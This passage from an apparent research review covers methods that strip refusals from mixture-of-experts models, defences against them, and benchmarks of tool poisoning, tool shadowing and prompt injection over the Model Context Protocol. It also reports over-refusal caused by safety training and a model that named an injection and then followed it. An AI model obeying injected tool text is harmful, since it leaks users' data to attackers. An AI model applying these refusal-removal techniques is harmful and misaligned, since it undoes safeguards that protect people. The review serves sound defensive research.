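| RASET | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% | 7.5 points |
| SteerMoE | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% | 10.9 points |
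| *SAFEx* | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 24.5 points |

SteerMoE is about 60% as successful as RASET by the loosest measure, but only about a quarter as successful by the strictest. Many of its apparent successes were repetitive, garbled or off topic, as one would expect if tokens had gone to experts unsuited to them. A study that reported only the loosest measure would make attacks on the router look much more effective than they are.

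To check the measures, three of the paper's authors labelled 150 responses and judged 59.3% to be successful attacks. Counting responses as successful if they were harmful and readable gave a rate of 81.3% and matched the authors' labels on 76.7% of responses. Also requiring specific, on-topic content lowered the rate to 63.3% and raised the match to 94.7%.

The comparison between methods doesn't isolate the effect of location, because RASET trains experts on harmful examples, while the other two methods only switch experts on or off. In a control on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same training on the same number of randomly chosen experts gave a strict success rate of 8.2%, compared with 61.5% for the selected experts.

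In this control, a random expert may process few of the tokens in a harmful request, so training it has little chance to change the answer. When the team ignored harmless requests and chose the experts with the highest routing scores, success was 58.5%, almost as high as with their own selection. Siddiky and colleagues found that an expert's activity poorly predicted the effect of switching it off, but activity may matter more for training, which can only work through experts that process the request. The experiment shows that changing a few active experts is enough to remove refusals, but not that those experts had been producing them.

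The routing shifted somewhat even though training didn't change the routers. On harmful requests, an average of 5.7 of the eight most used experts stayed the same after training, compared with about seven on coding and translation.

### How much refusal one expert carries

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* first calculated the refusal direction from a layer's full output, which includes the contributions of the experts, the attention part and all earlier layers. Subtracting this direction raised attack success to between 66% and 94% in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, with three different system prompts (instructions that a developer places before every conversation).

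They then calculated a direction v_e from the output of a single expert e and changed the layer's output to

new output = output − c·p_e·v_e

where p_e is the router's probability for that expert and c sets the strength. When the search could choose an expert from any layer, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that one expert recovered 78% of the full method's attack success on average. When the expert had to come from the layer that the full method used, the figure was 54%.

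These percentages include harmful answers the models gave without steering. OLMoE, for example, answered 64% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and full steering raised this to 90%. Subtracting the unsteered rates lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the expert from the fixed layer didn't raise attack success. The unrestricted search also had many more candidates, so its higher figure partly reflects a better chance of finding one that worked.

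The gap suggests that some of the refusal signal lies outside the experts. Safety instructions in the system prompt seemed to widen it. With steering restricted to the full method's layer, recovery fell from 76% without a system prompt to about half with one. The researchers suggest that attention, which lets the model draw on earlier instructions, is responsible for more of the refusal when there is a system prompt. They didn't test this directly by steering through attention alone. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, a 2026 study of a 320-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, points out that nobody had measured how much of the refusal signal comes from experts and how much from attention.

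Routing records did not reliably show which experts to steer. In gpt-oss-20b without a system prompt, steering the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless requests succeeded 32% of the time on average, compared with 12% for experts chosen at random from the rest. In Mixtral and OLMoE, choosing experts by their routing records gave no reliable advantage. One possible reason is that some experts detect harmful requests while others help produce the refusal, and routing records might identify only the first kind.

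### Steering without redirecting tokens

Adding a vector to a model's activations can unintentionally change which experts the router selects. If the router's matrix is R and its input is h, adding u to h changes the scores from Rh to Rh + Ru.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, avoid this by removing the part of u that affects the scores:

u′ = u − QQᵀu

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that together cover every direction the router responds to, so Ru′ = 0. For example, if a router used only the first of two numbers, (1, 4) would become (0, 4). This usually leaves most directions available for steering. A Mixtral router, for instance, has eight rows, so it responds to at most eight of the 4,096 directions in its input. Because the altered activations can still affect later routers, the method also corrects the inputs to selected ones, using an unsteered run of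 the model as the reference.

The team first tested whether changes in routing interfere with steering. Four existing steering methods had an average attack success rate of 9.5% on Mixtral, which rose to 51.8% when the researchers kept the original routing, so accidental rerouting evidently weakened those methods. Steering doesn't always require keeping the original routing, though. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that subtracting the refusal direction succeeded 77% to 92% of the time on Mixtral even though the routing was free to change.

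Across six models, RARE reached an average attack success rate of 53.3%, compared with 46.3% for SteerMoE and 8.9% with no intervention. MMLU accuracy was 67.8% with RARE, 64.5% with SteerMoE and 77.8% with neither. Preserving the routing explains only part of RARE's result, because the simplest way of choosing u, a difference of averages, succeeded only 21.5% of the time with the same protection for the router. The success rates come from a harm classifier without the stricter quality check in *RASET*, which matters for a comparison with SteerMoE.

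Steering inside the experts' normal routes can make answers more accurate as well as remove refusals. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, this method raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 58.6%.

### Keeping the routing close to a safe model

The best evidence for the router view comes from a method for preventing damage during fine-tuning. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, compared the routing of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. For the last token of each request, they measured

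drift = sum over experts of p_e·log(p_e/q_e)

where p_e is the original model's routing weight for expert e and q_e is the fine-tuned model's. If two experts originally have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the drift is 0.18. It is zero if the weights stay the same.

Drift and harmful answers rose together in three models, even when the training data was harmless. Both could rise because training continued, so this doesn't show that drift causes harmful answers. Kim and colleagues therefore developed SafeMoE, which interrupts ordinary fine-tuning with training steps that reduce the drift on 100 harmful requests.

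The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to requests from JailbreakBench. The first three rows used 5,000 examples of a useful task mixed with 500 harmful ones, and the others used 500 harmful examples and no useful ones.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, dialogue summaries | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0% | 64% | 17% |
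| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dialogue summaries | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

SafeMoE lowered accuracy on the useful tasks by at most about one point and added about 2% to the training time. It also cut unsafe answers from 58% to 2% when fine-tuning could change every weight in OLMoE. SaLoRA, which keeps adapters away from safety directions, did much worse in the same comparison. With SaLoRA, 24% of OLMoE's answers and 66% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's were unsafe after training on summaries.

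The drift penalty may preserve refusals by keeping harmful requests going to the right experts, even if the experts themselves have changed. It may also preserve the activations that normally cause refusals. Routing depends on activations from earlier layers, so the training steps that reduce drift can adjust other weights as well as the routers. To separate these effects, researchers could take a model that had lost its refusals, force it to use the original routing, and see whether the refusals returned.

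SafeMoE was much less effective against an attack aimed at the experts. When Zhang and colleagues applied it during RASET training, strict attack success on three models fell only from 61.2% to 46.2%. Harmful requests still reached the experts that the attack had changed, so protecting the routing isn't enough when the experts themselves are unsafe. SafeMoE also protects a model only if whoever trains it chooses to use SafeMoE, as a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers might.

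### A shortcut in safety training

Safety training can also rely too heavily on routing. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that training all the weights teaches a model to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse them. This would improve the model's test results while leaving the experts that produce harmful answers largely unrepaired.

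They tested this by recording OLMoE's original routing on jailbreak prompts, then forcing safety-trained versions to use the same routing on those prompts. They compared full safety training with RASA, their own repair method. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses to three kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full training | Full training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
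|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasive wording | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the old routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement from full training, but very little of the improvement from RASA. Even with the old routing, the fully trained model was safer than the original, so training had also changed how its experts or other parts responded to harmful requests.

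On jailbreak prompts, full training had moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had, so forcing the old routing was a much bigger change for the fully trained model. The test lacks a control that randomly disturbs each model's routing by the same amount, so some of the lost safety may come from disruption rather than from the return to the original routes.

RASA tries to repair the experts without letting training take the shortcut. It uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim: a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. For each expert, it calculates

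difference = (how often jailbreaks activate it) − (how often plain requests activate it)

and selects the 10% to 15% of experts in each layer with the largest differences. If an expert is active for 30% of jailbreaks and 10% of plain requests, for example, its difference is 0.2. Training then alternates between two steps.

In the expert step, RASA freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to refuse the jailbreaks. For a jailbreak x and a refusal with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the loss is

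L_expert = −sum over t of log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

which falls as the model becomes more likely to write the refusal. In the router step, RASA freezes the experts and trains the router to give jailbreaks and plain requests similar routing:

L_router = average over layers of KL(p_plain ‖ p_jailbreak)

The loss applies KL divergence, the formula Kim and colleagues use for drift, to the average routing weights for each kind of prompt. It therefore pushes the routing of jailbreaks back towards that of requests the model already refuses.

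The repair trains both the experts and the router because each step covers a weakness in the other. Training only the router leaves the experts unrepaired. Training only the experts can leave unselected experts open to new jailbreaks, and it can send more harmless requests to experts that have learned to refuse. In one OLMoE test, skipping the router step raised over-refusal by 12 percentage points.

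Liang and colleagues also tested the selected experts directly by restoring their original weights, which cut OLMoE's harmless responses from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts left the rate at 92%, but this control is weaker than it looks because RASA had never changed most of the experts in a random sample. A more informative test put the repaired experts into the original model. This raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%, so repaired experts can provide much of the benefit without the retrained router.

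The studies disagree about which layers matter. In OLMoE, RASA selected experts almost entirely from the first four of 16 layers, and none after the sixth. Kim and colleagues found that protecting only the upper eight layers of the same model worked about as well as protecting all of them. Liang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Experts in early layers varied a lot between batches of prompts, so they often ranked highest, but averaging over all batches spread the selection almost evenly across the layers. The concentration in early layers may therefore reflect how RASA picks experts more than where refusals arise.

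### Adaptive attacks and over-refusal

After training on all three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B responded harmlessly 98% to 100% of the time. Training on one kind often didn't protect against the others. After training on persuasive prompts, Qwen responded harmlessly to all the persuasive prompts in the test but to none of the flipped-text prompts. The high scores therefore apply most directly to the kinds of jailbreak used in training.

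SafeMoE did little against these jailbreaks, and 8% to 13% of Qwen's responses were harmless. This isn't a fair test of SafeMoE's main purpose, which is to preserve a model's existing refusals. It can't be expected to teach a model to refuse jailbreaks it previously answered.

Liang and colleagues tested RASA against an attacker who knew how it worked by optimising text to obtain harmful answers while avoiding the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after full safety training and 12% after RASA. This result is encouraging because the attack targeted RASA's most obvious weakness, but the test covered only one kind of attack on one small model.

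Attacks spread over longer conversations were harder to defend against. On a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks spread over several messages, harmless responses rose from 18% to 68% in OLMoE and from 6% to 76% in Qwen. Against AI agents that adapted to the model's replies, only 20% of OLMoE's responses were harmless with RASA. A version trained on whole conversations still reached only 45% to 55%.

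RASA also made the models refuse more harmless questions. After training on all three jailbreaks, refusals of harmless questions in XSTest rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or improved. Full safety training led to much more over-refusal, between 50% and 97%, so some of its near-perfect safety scores may come from refusing almost anything that looked suspicious.

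### Repairing experts that the router can't avoid

To make refusals less dependent on the router, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) in *SEAL* attach low-rank adapters to the shared experts, which are always active. They train the adapters to favor safe answers over unsafe ones and leave the router and the other experts unchanged. The adapters add at most 0.25% to the number of parameters.

The table shows attack success before and after the repair. In the last column, an attacker fine-tunes the model on 300 harmful examples.

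| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

The average score on five tests of ordinary ability fell by no more than 0.7 points. The repair worked well against plain requests, much less well against jailbreaks, and only modestly against harmful fine-tuning. It is hard to write a prompt that avoids an expert that processes every token, but an attacker who can train the model can still change that expert's weights or make other parts of the model outweigh it.

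Meng and colleagues also combined the repair with a defence that protects the router. The attack success rate fell to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. This is a practical reason to protect both the router and the experts, whichever contributes more to refusals in a particular model.

### Routing between unsafe adapters

A router can also produce safer answers from components that are individually unsafe. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with Mistral-7B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model, and trained a separate adapter on unsafe answers for each of 18 kinds of harm. They then froze the adapters and trained a new router to combine two of them at every layer, using 800 safe answers that gave useful information instead of just refusing. This method shares the name SafeMoE with Kim and colleagues' penalty on drift,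 but the two are unrelated.

The share of safe answers rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, and their average informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. The same approach raised the share from 11.6% to 62.4% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The safe training answers covered only four kinds of harm, but the models improved on the others too.

Two controls help to explain the result. When the team trained the adapters on a fixed refusal instead of unsafe answers, the combined model refused almost everything and scored about 5 for informativeness. When they fine-tuned Mistral directly on the 800 safe answers, its safety score stayed close to the original. The unsafe adapters therefore contributed useful knowledge, and the router could combine them to produce behaviour that none had learned separately. Ding's colluding adapters also had very different effects together than separately, but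 here the combination made the model safer.

This is strong evidence that a router can control whether answers are safe, but that safety is unusually easy to remove, because anyone with the weights could load one of the unsafe adapters directly. Even a company that hosts the model without releasing its weights would have to store and protect a set of adapters trained to give harmful answers.

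## Tool interfaces: what the model reads, how it is misled and what can be checked

A tool interface has no trained weights. It affects a model only through text, and outsiders write much of that text. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory lists more than 18,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to AI applications.

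### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from Thursday's meeting and email them to a colleague. The assistant has access to a notes server and an email server. The table follows the sequence in *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification.

| Step | What happens | Where untrusted text enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Listing | The application asks each server for its tools and loads their names, descriptions and parameters for the model to read. | The server's operator writes all of it. |
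| 2. Choosing | The model picks the notes search and fills in its parameters. | Nothing new enters, but the parameter list affects what information the model hands over. |
| 3. Running | The application may check the call or ask the user, then sends it to the server, which runs its own code. | Nothing enters. The model never sees the code. |
| 4. Returning | The application gives the result to the model. | The server writes the reply, which may contain other people's text, such as a shared note. |
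| 5. Continuing | The model reads the result and calls the email tool. | All the earlier text is still there. |

The model reads tool definitions and results in one sequence of tokens, together with the user's request. The protocol labels each field, but the labels don't stop the model from following instructions inside a field. Tool poisoning means putting misleading instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. Prompt injection is the broader term for planting instructions in any material that a model processes, including tool results. A legitimate server can also deliver an injection, for example if a stranger has written one into a shared note.

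People often install servers from strangers, as they do with shared adapters. Unlike a downloaded adapter file, a server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA recounts, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

### How a tool that never runs can misdirect another

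The application loads tool descriptions before the model chooses a tool, so a description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool. Suppose the assistant also has a quotation-of-the-day tool whose description includes a false rule about adding a recipient to outgoing email. When the user asks the assistant to email the meeting notes, the model calls the trusted email tool and adds the attacker's address. The quotation tool never runs, so the log contains only an otherwise normal call to a trusted tool with one odd parameter. This is usually called tool shadowing. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites MCP-ITP, an automated attack in which the poisoned tool never runs, with a reported success rate of 84.2%.

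Checking servers one at a time can't rule this out, because the damage depends on what other tools the model has. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog similarly treats risk as a property of the whole session. Ding's paired adapters also did harm only in combination, but both were malicious, whereas the tool that does the damage in tool shadowing can contain nothing malicious.

A description can also mislead without giving a harmful instruction. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two real tools that look up programming documentation. One has a description full of superlatives that urges models to use it for any coding task, and a model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other. Names can also cause confusion, because the specification asks for unique names only within each server. Two servers can both offer a tool called "search", and it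 is up to the application to tell them apart.

### How models and frameworks compare

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the broadest test of tool poisoning on recent models. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools. Eleven of the connections used frameworks (software libraries for building agents), and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface directly.

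In each of the 9,720 combinations, the model received a harmless request. It had access to an honest server with five tools for handling files and web requests, a malicious server with a poisoned tool, and a folder containing a planted secret. An attack counted as successful if a separate logging server received a request meant for the attacker's address, or if the framework carried out a call that read the secret or targeted that address. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. A second full run produced the same outcome in 93.5% of combinations.

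Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict. The logging server received the secret itself in 255 cases, or 2.8%. Many of the other successes were calls to the attacker's own tools, which in this experiment recorded the call but sent nothing over the network. The true risk probably lies between 2.8% and 22.9%.

The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Model | Attack success |
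|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models were much safer within Anthropic's range but not within Mistral's, where the rate doubled from one generation to the next. The study didn't measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack, so a low rate could partly reflect poor tool use. This might explain why DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

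In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the instruction as a prompt injection but then followed it.

Nine of the 12 setups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of how they handle tools, although none of them inspects descriptions for attacks:

- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked 250 combinations before the model ran. Without those, its rate would be 25%, in line with the others.
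- AG2 had a rate of 4.6%. Its models still wrote the malicious calls, but the framework rarely completed them.
- smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training carries over less well to this format.

Some effects of the framework don't show up in the averages. For a typical model, the highest and lowest rates among the nine similar setups differed by about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick they differed by 36.5 points.

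Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. They tried four tool poisoning attacks on seven finished applications, including Claude Desktop and Cline, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all but one. Because the model barely varied, the tests show that applications differ but don't show that they differ more than models do. Finished applications can also add approval screens and other checks, so they can differ more than the libraries they are built on.

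All these attacks had to work within a short exchange. *SEAL* (by Zhou, Li and colleagues, and unrelated to the repair method of that name) found that simple tool poisoning became much less effective over a 20-round task, but an optimised version remained effective.

### Attacks at different stages of a call

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested attacks at every stage of a tool call, including the results the tool returns. They altered 304 tools in real use to make 405 malicious ones, and built 2,000 test cases around 65 ordinary tasks. The tools actually ran, and the team judged success by checking the workspace afterwards, for example for a changed file.

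They tested ten models, the newest from 2025. The table shows the five basic attacks, with GPT-5 alongside the average.

| Where the attack entered | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Parameter that the tool doesn't need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| Result that impersonates the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| Result that imitates an error message | 39.2% | 1.3% |
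| Document retrieved by an honest tool | 20.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 almost always resisted attacks that used false users or false error messages, but it followed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. A model that does well at one stage of tool use may therefore do badly at another, and testing only tool descriptions would not show this.

The figures for unneeded parameters overstate the risk. In the paper's examples, the extra parameter is the name of the language model. A model that supplies its name might still refuse to supply a password, which is far more sensitive.

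Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern, with the highest rates of both task completion and attack success. The newest Claude models in the July 2026 test don't, so more capable models aren't always more vulnerable.

### Does MCP make attacks easier?

The studies above all used MCP, so they can't show whether the protocol itself adds risk. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) compared five MCP servers with equivalent tools that the application called directly. It kept the attack text, prompting and network delay the same, so the direct connection is a kind of matched control. Of the 847 scenarios, 710 came from two earlier benchmarks and 137 were new.

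They report that MCP increases attack success by "23–41%". These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest of the three increases they measured.

| Attack | Direct connection | MCP | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Attack that spreads between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
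| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

The study also tested attacks through sampling, a feature that lets a server send prompts to the application's model. These attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time and had no direct equivalent for comparison. If the overall MCP figure includes them, the doubling isn't a like-for-like comparison.

The protocol makes it easy to combine servers from different sources, which helps explain the attacks that spread between them. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the malicious server was the only one, and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. Why the other attacks work better through MCP is less clear, since the model should read much the same text either way. Differences in how the two setups present that text could account for some of the gap.

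The study is also dated, because it used 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) and the protocol's first version. The comparison would be worth repeating with models that now resist almost all tool poisoning.

### What the current rules require

The latest Model Context Protocol specification took effect on 28 July 2026. It tightens the rules for logging in to servers and deprecates sampling, which still works for now but should not be adopted in new software. According to the project, a server may now send the application a request only while handling one that the application sent. These changes limit some of the routes that Maloyan and Namiot studied, but tool descriptions and results still reach the model as text.

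The specification separates firm requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Servers must check their inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools and clean up their outputs. A malicious server can ignore these rules, so a user's protection depends mainly on the application, and most of the application's duties are only recommendations. It should let a person deny calls, show the inputs before sending them, check results before the model reads them and keep a log. It must distrust a server's annotations, which are labels describing how its tools behave, unless the server itself is trusted.

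The NSA's guidance from May 2026 predates this version, but most of its advice still applies. It recommends separating tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, giving each tool only the access it needs, and running tools in a sandbox that limits what they can reach. It also recommends filtering outgoing connections and treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a security review.

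Nobody in the software chain has taken full responsibility for tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said applications should review tool calls. LangChain, which develops a popular framework, said its library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which maintain other frameworks, said they expect users to connect only to trusted servers.

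### Checking descriptions, or replacing them

The simplest defence is to scan tool descriptions for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as telling the model to use that tool instead. The scanner missed attacks that placed the instruction outside the description or worded it less directly.

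A trained classifier can examine the whole conversation, but it can also block useful work. Zhang and colleagues tested one called MCIP, which cut average attack success from 40.4% to 28.7% but also reduced task completion from 56.5% to 48.9%. The trade-off was especially poor for GPT-5, with attack success falling by less than 4 percentage points and task completion by 14.

Ye and colleagues' system, TRUSTDESC, discards the supplier's description and writes a new one from the tool's code in three stages.

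1. It finds the code that runs when a model calls the tool and removes everything the call can't reach. In one example, a paper search tool shared code that could filter by year, but the tool never used that option, so the description shouldn't mention it.
2. It deletes the programmers' comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words, because an attacker could use any of these to influence the new description. A language model then describes what the remaining code does.
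3. It turns the description's claims into small tasks, runs them and removes any claims that fail. One draft said that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks with 52 real tools. Task success was 4.3% higher on average than with the original descriptions. Each new description took about 26 seconds and cost about 1.3 cents to write, and using them increased running costs by 4%.

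The system was less successful at steering models away from bad tools. Models still chose the faulty version of a tool 14.5% of the time when the researchers disabled two of its main functions, and 41.6% of the time when they removed its security checks instead. An accurate description of what a tool does may not reveal a missing safeguard. The researchers also simulated an attacker who kept changing names in the code to influence the description. The attacker's success rate stayed high, between 44.7% and 67.4% over 15 rounds, but did not rise steadily, which suggests that repeated attempts gave little advantage.

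TRUSTDESC needs the source code and assumes the code isn't itself malicious. It can't protect users from a remote server whose code they can't inspect, or from harmful text in a tool's results.

### Signing messages and separating servers

Maloyan and Namiot propose ATTESTMCP, an extension to the protocol. A trusted organisation, such as the maker of a large AI application, issues each server a certificate listing what the server may do. Every message carries a code computed from its contents and a secret key, so the application can detect a forged or altered message. A timestamp and a single-use number stop an attacker from resending an old message. The extension also labels prompts that come from servers and requires permission before data moves from one server to another.

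| Attack | MCP | With ATTESTMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack that spreads between servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Attack through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 when the application had already checked the certificate. Both are negligible next to the half-second or more that a language model usually takes to respond.

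The larger cost is in completed tasks. In a separate test, Maloyan and Namiot varied how strictly the application separated its servers:

| Data moving between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

ATTESTMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, but its 8.7% success rate for attacks between servers matches the rate for its strictest setting. If the main experiment used that setting, the low attack rate came with the loss of about a third of completed tasks. If it asked the user, some other part of the extension must explain the drop from 31.7%. The experiment doesn't test the parts separately, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

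A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is safe to follow. A malicious server with a valid certificate can sign a poisoned description, and a benign one can sign a web page that contains an injection. The study also didn't test ATTESTMCP against attackers who knew about it and tried to get around it. The Model Context Protocol project's list of July 2026 changes to the protocol doesn't include such certificates or signatures.

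### Asking the user

Both the specification and ATTESTMCP rely mainly on user confirmation, which works only if the user notices the problem. Huang and colleagues found that some approval windows display every parameter but make the user scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data can be out of view. People who approve dozens of calls a day may also stop reading them. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that their results assume careful users.

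The NSA warns that, once approved, a server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without asking again. An application can detect a changed description by storing a hash of the approved text, a short code that changes if the text does, and asking the user again when the hash no longer matches. This prevents a silent switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not an attack in the description that the user first approved.

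If the assistant asked only about risky actions, users would find it easier to take each question seriously. In the meeting notes example, the assistant could search without asking, then show the user the full list of recipients before sending the email.

### Rules that hold whatever the model does

Safety training in an adapter, a projector or a router makes a harmful response less likely, but an unusual input can make it likely again. A tool interface allows a different kind of protection, because the model can only request an action and ordinary code has to carry it out. If the email tool's code accepts only addresses within the company, no wording in a description can make it send the notes outside it. Such limits can be effective even when they weren't designed as a defence, as in AG2, where models wrote malicious calls as they did elsewhere but few went through.

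A list of permitted actions isn't enough if the harm comes from combining them. One solution is to let permissions only narrow as the agent combines tools. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a 2026 proposal of this type called ChainCaps, which nobody has yet built for MCP. In its simplest form, the idea is

permissions for A and B together = (permissions for A) ∩ (permissions for B)

where ∩ means that only permissions on both lists remain. Suppose the assistant may summarise the meeting notes and email them within the company, and may summarise a public web page and email it to anyone. A summary that draws on both can go only to people in the company. Adding more sources can remove permissions but never restore them.

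The rule still works if the web page contains an injection, because the code applies it without consulting the model. The drawback is that an assistant can lose permissions it still needs during a long task. After reading one confidential file, it might be unable to email a customer an hour later, even about something unrelated. Tracking which sources affected each output would help, but it is difficult because a language model can draw on anything it has read.

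The March post on the MCP blog quotes a simpler proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted content or can send data out, and never allow all three once untrusted content has entered the session. A malicious server could mislabel its own tools, so the application's operator would need to assign the labels.

These rules cover only actions that pass through the code that enforces them. An agent that can run any command on a computer could send data without using the email tool. Someone who controls the application can also switch the rules off, just as someone with a model's weights can remove a safety adapter. This second weakness matters less against tool poisoning, because the attacker usually controls only a server and the person running the application wants the protection.

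Code also can't check whether every use of an allowed action is safe. The NSA describes tools for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that received access to all of a user's projects. A malicious or compromised tool could copy a private project into a public one using only the read and write access the user had authorised. Separate permissions for each project would have prevented that leak. But if the user wants the assistant to publish a summary of private work, the rules have to allow it, and simple code can't reliably detect anything in the summary that the user meant to keep secret.

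## Whether connectors matter more than equally small changes elsewhere

Small edits to adapters, projectors and routers have removed many of a model's refusals. But connectors matter more than other parts only if equally small edits elsewhere do much less. Dense models have no routers, because every parameter helps process every token, yet researchers have weakened or strengthened their refusals by changing ordinary weights and activations.

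### Refusal directions in dense models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They calculated candidate refusal directions at different layers and token positions, then chose the one that best controlled refusals on separate prompts. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of 100 new harmful requests.

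Arditi and colleagues removed only one direction, but they removed it from the activations of every token at every layer. To get the same effect by editing weights, they had to change every matrix that adds to those activations, which is 65 matrices in a 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B. The result shows that refusals depend on very few directions, but not that they depend on one small component.

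The effect also varied with the system prompt. The edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but 22.6% with its default one. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 74.8% and 79.2%.

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Mixtures of the directions in a set also controlled refusals, as long as no direction had a negative weight.

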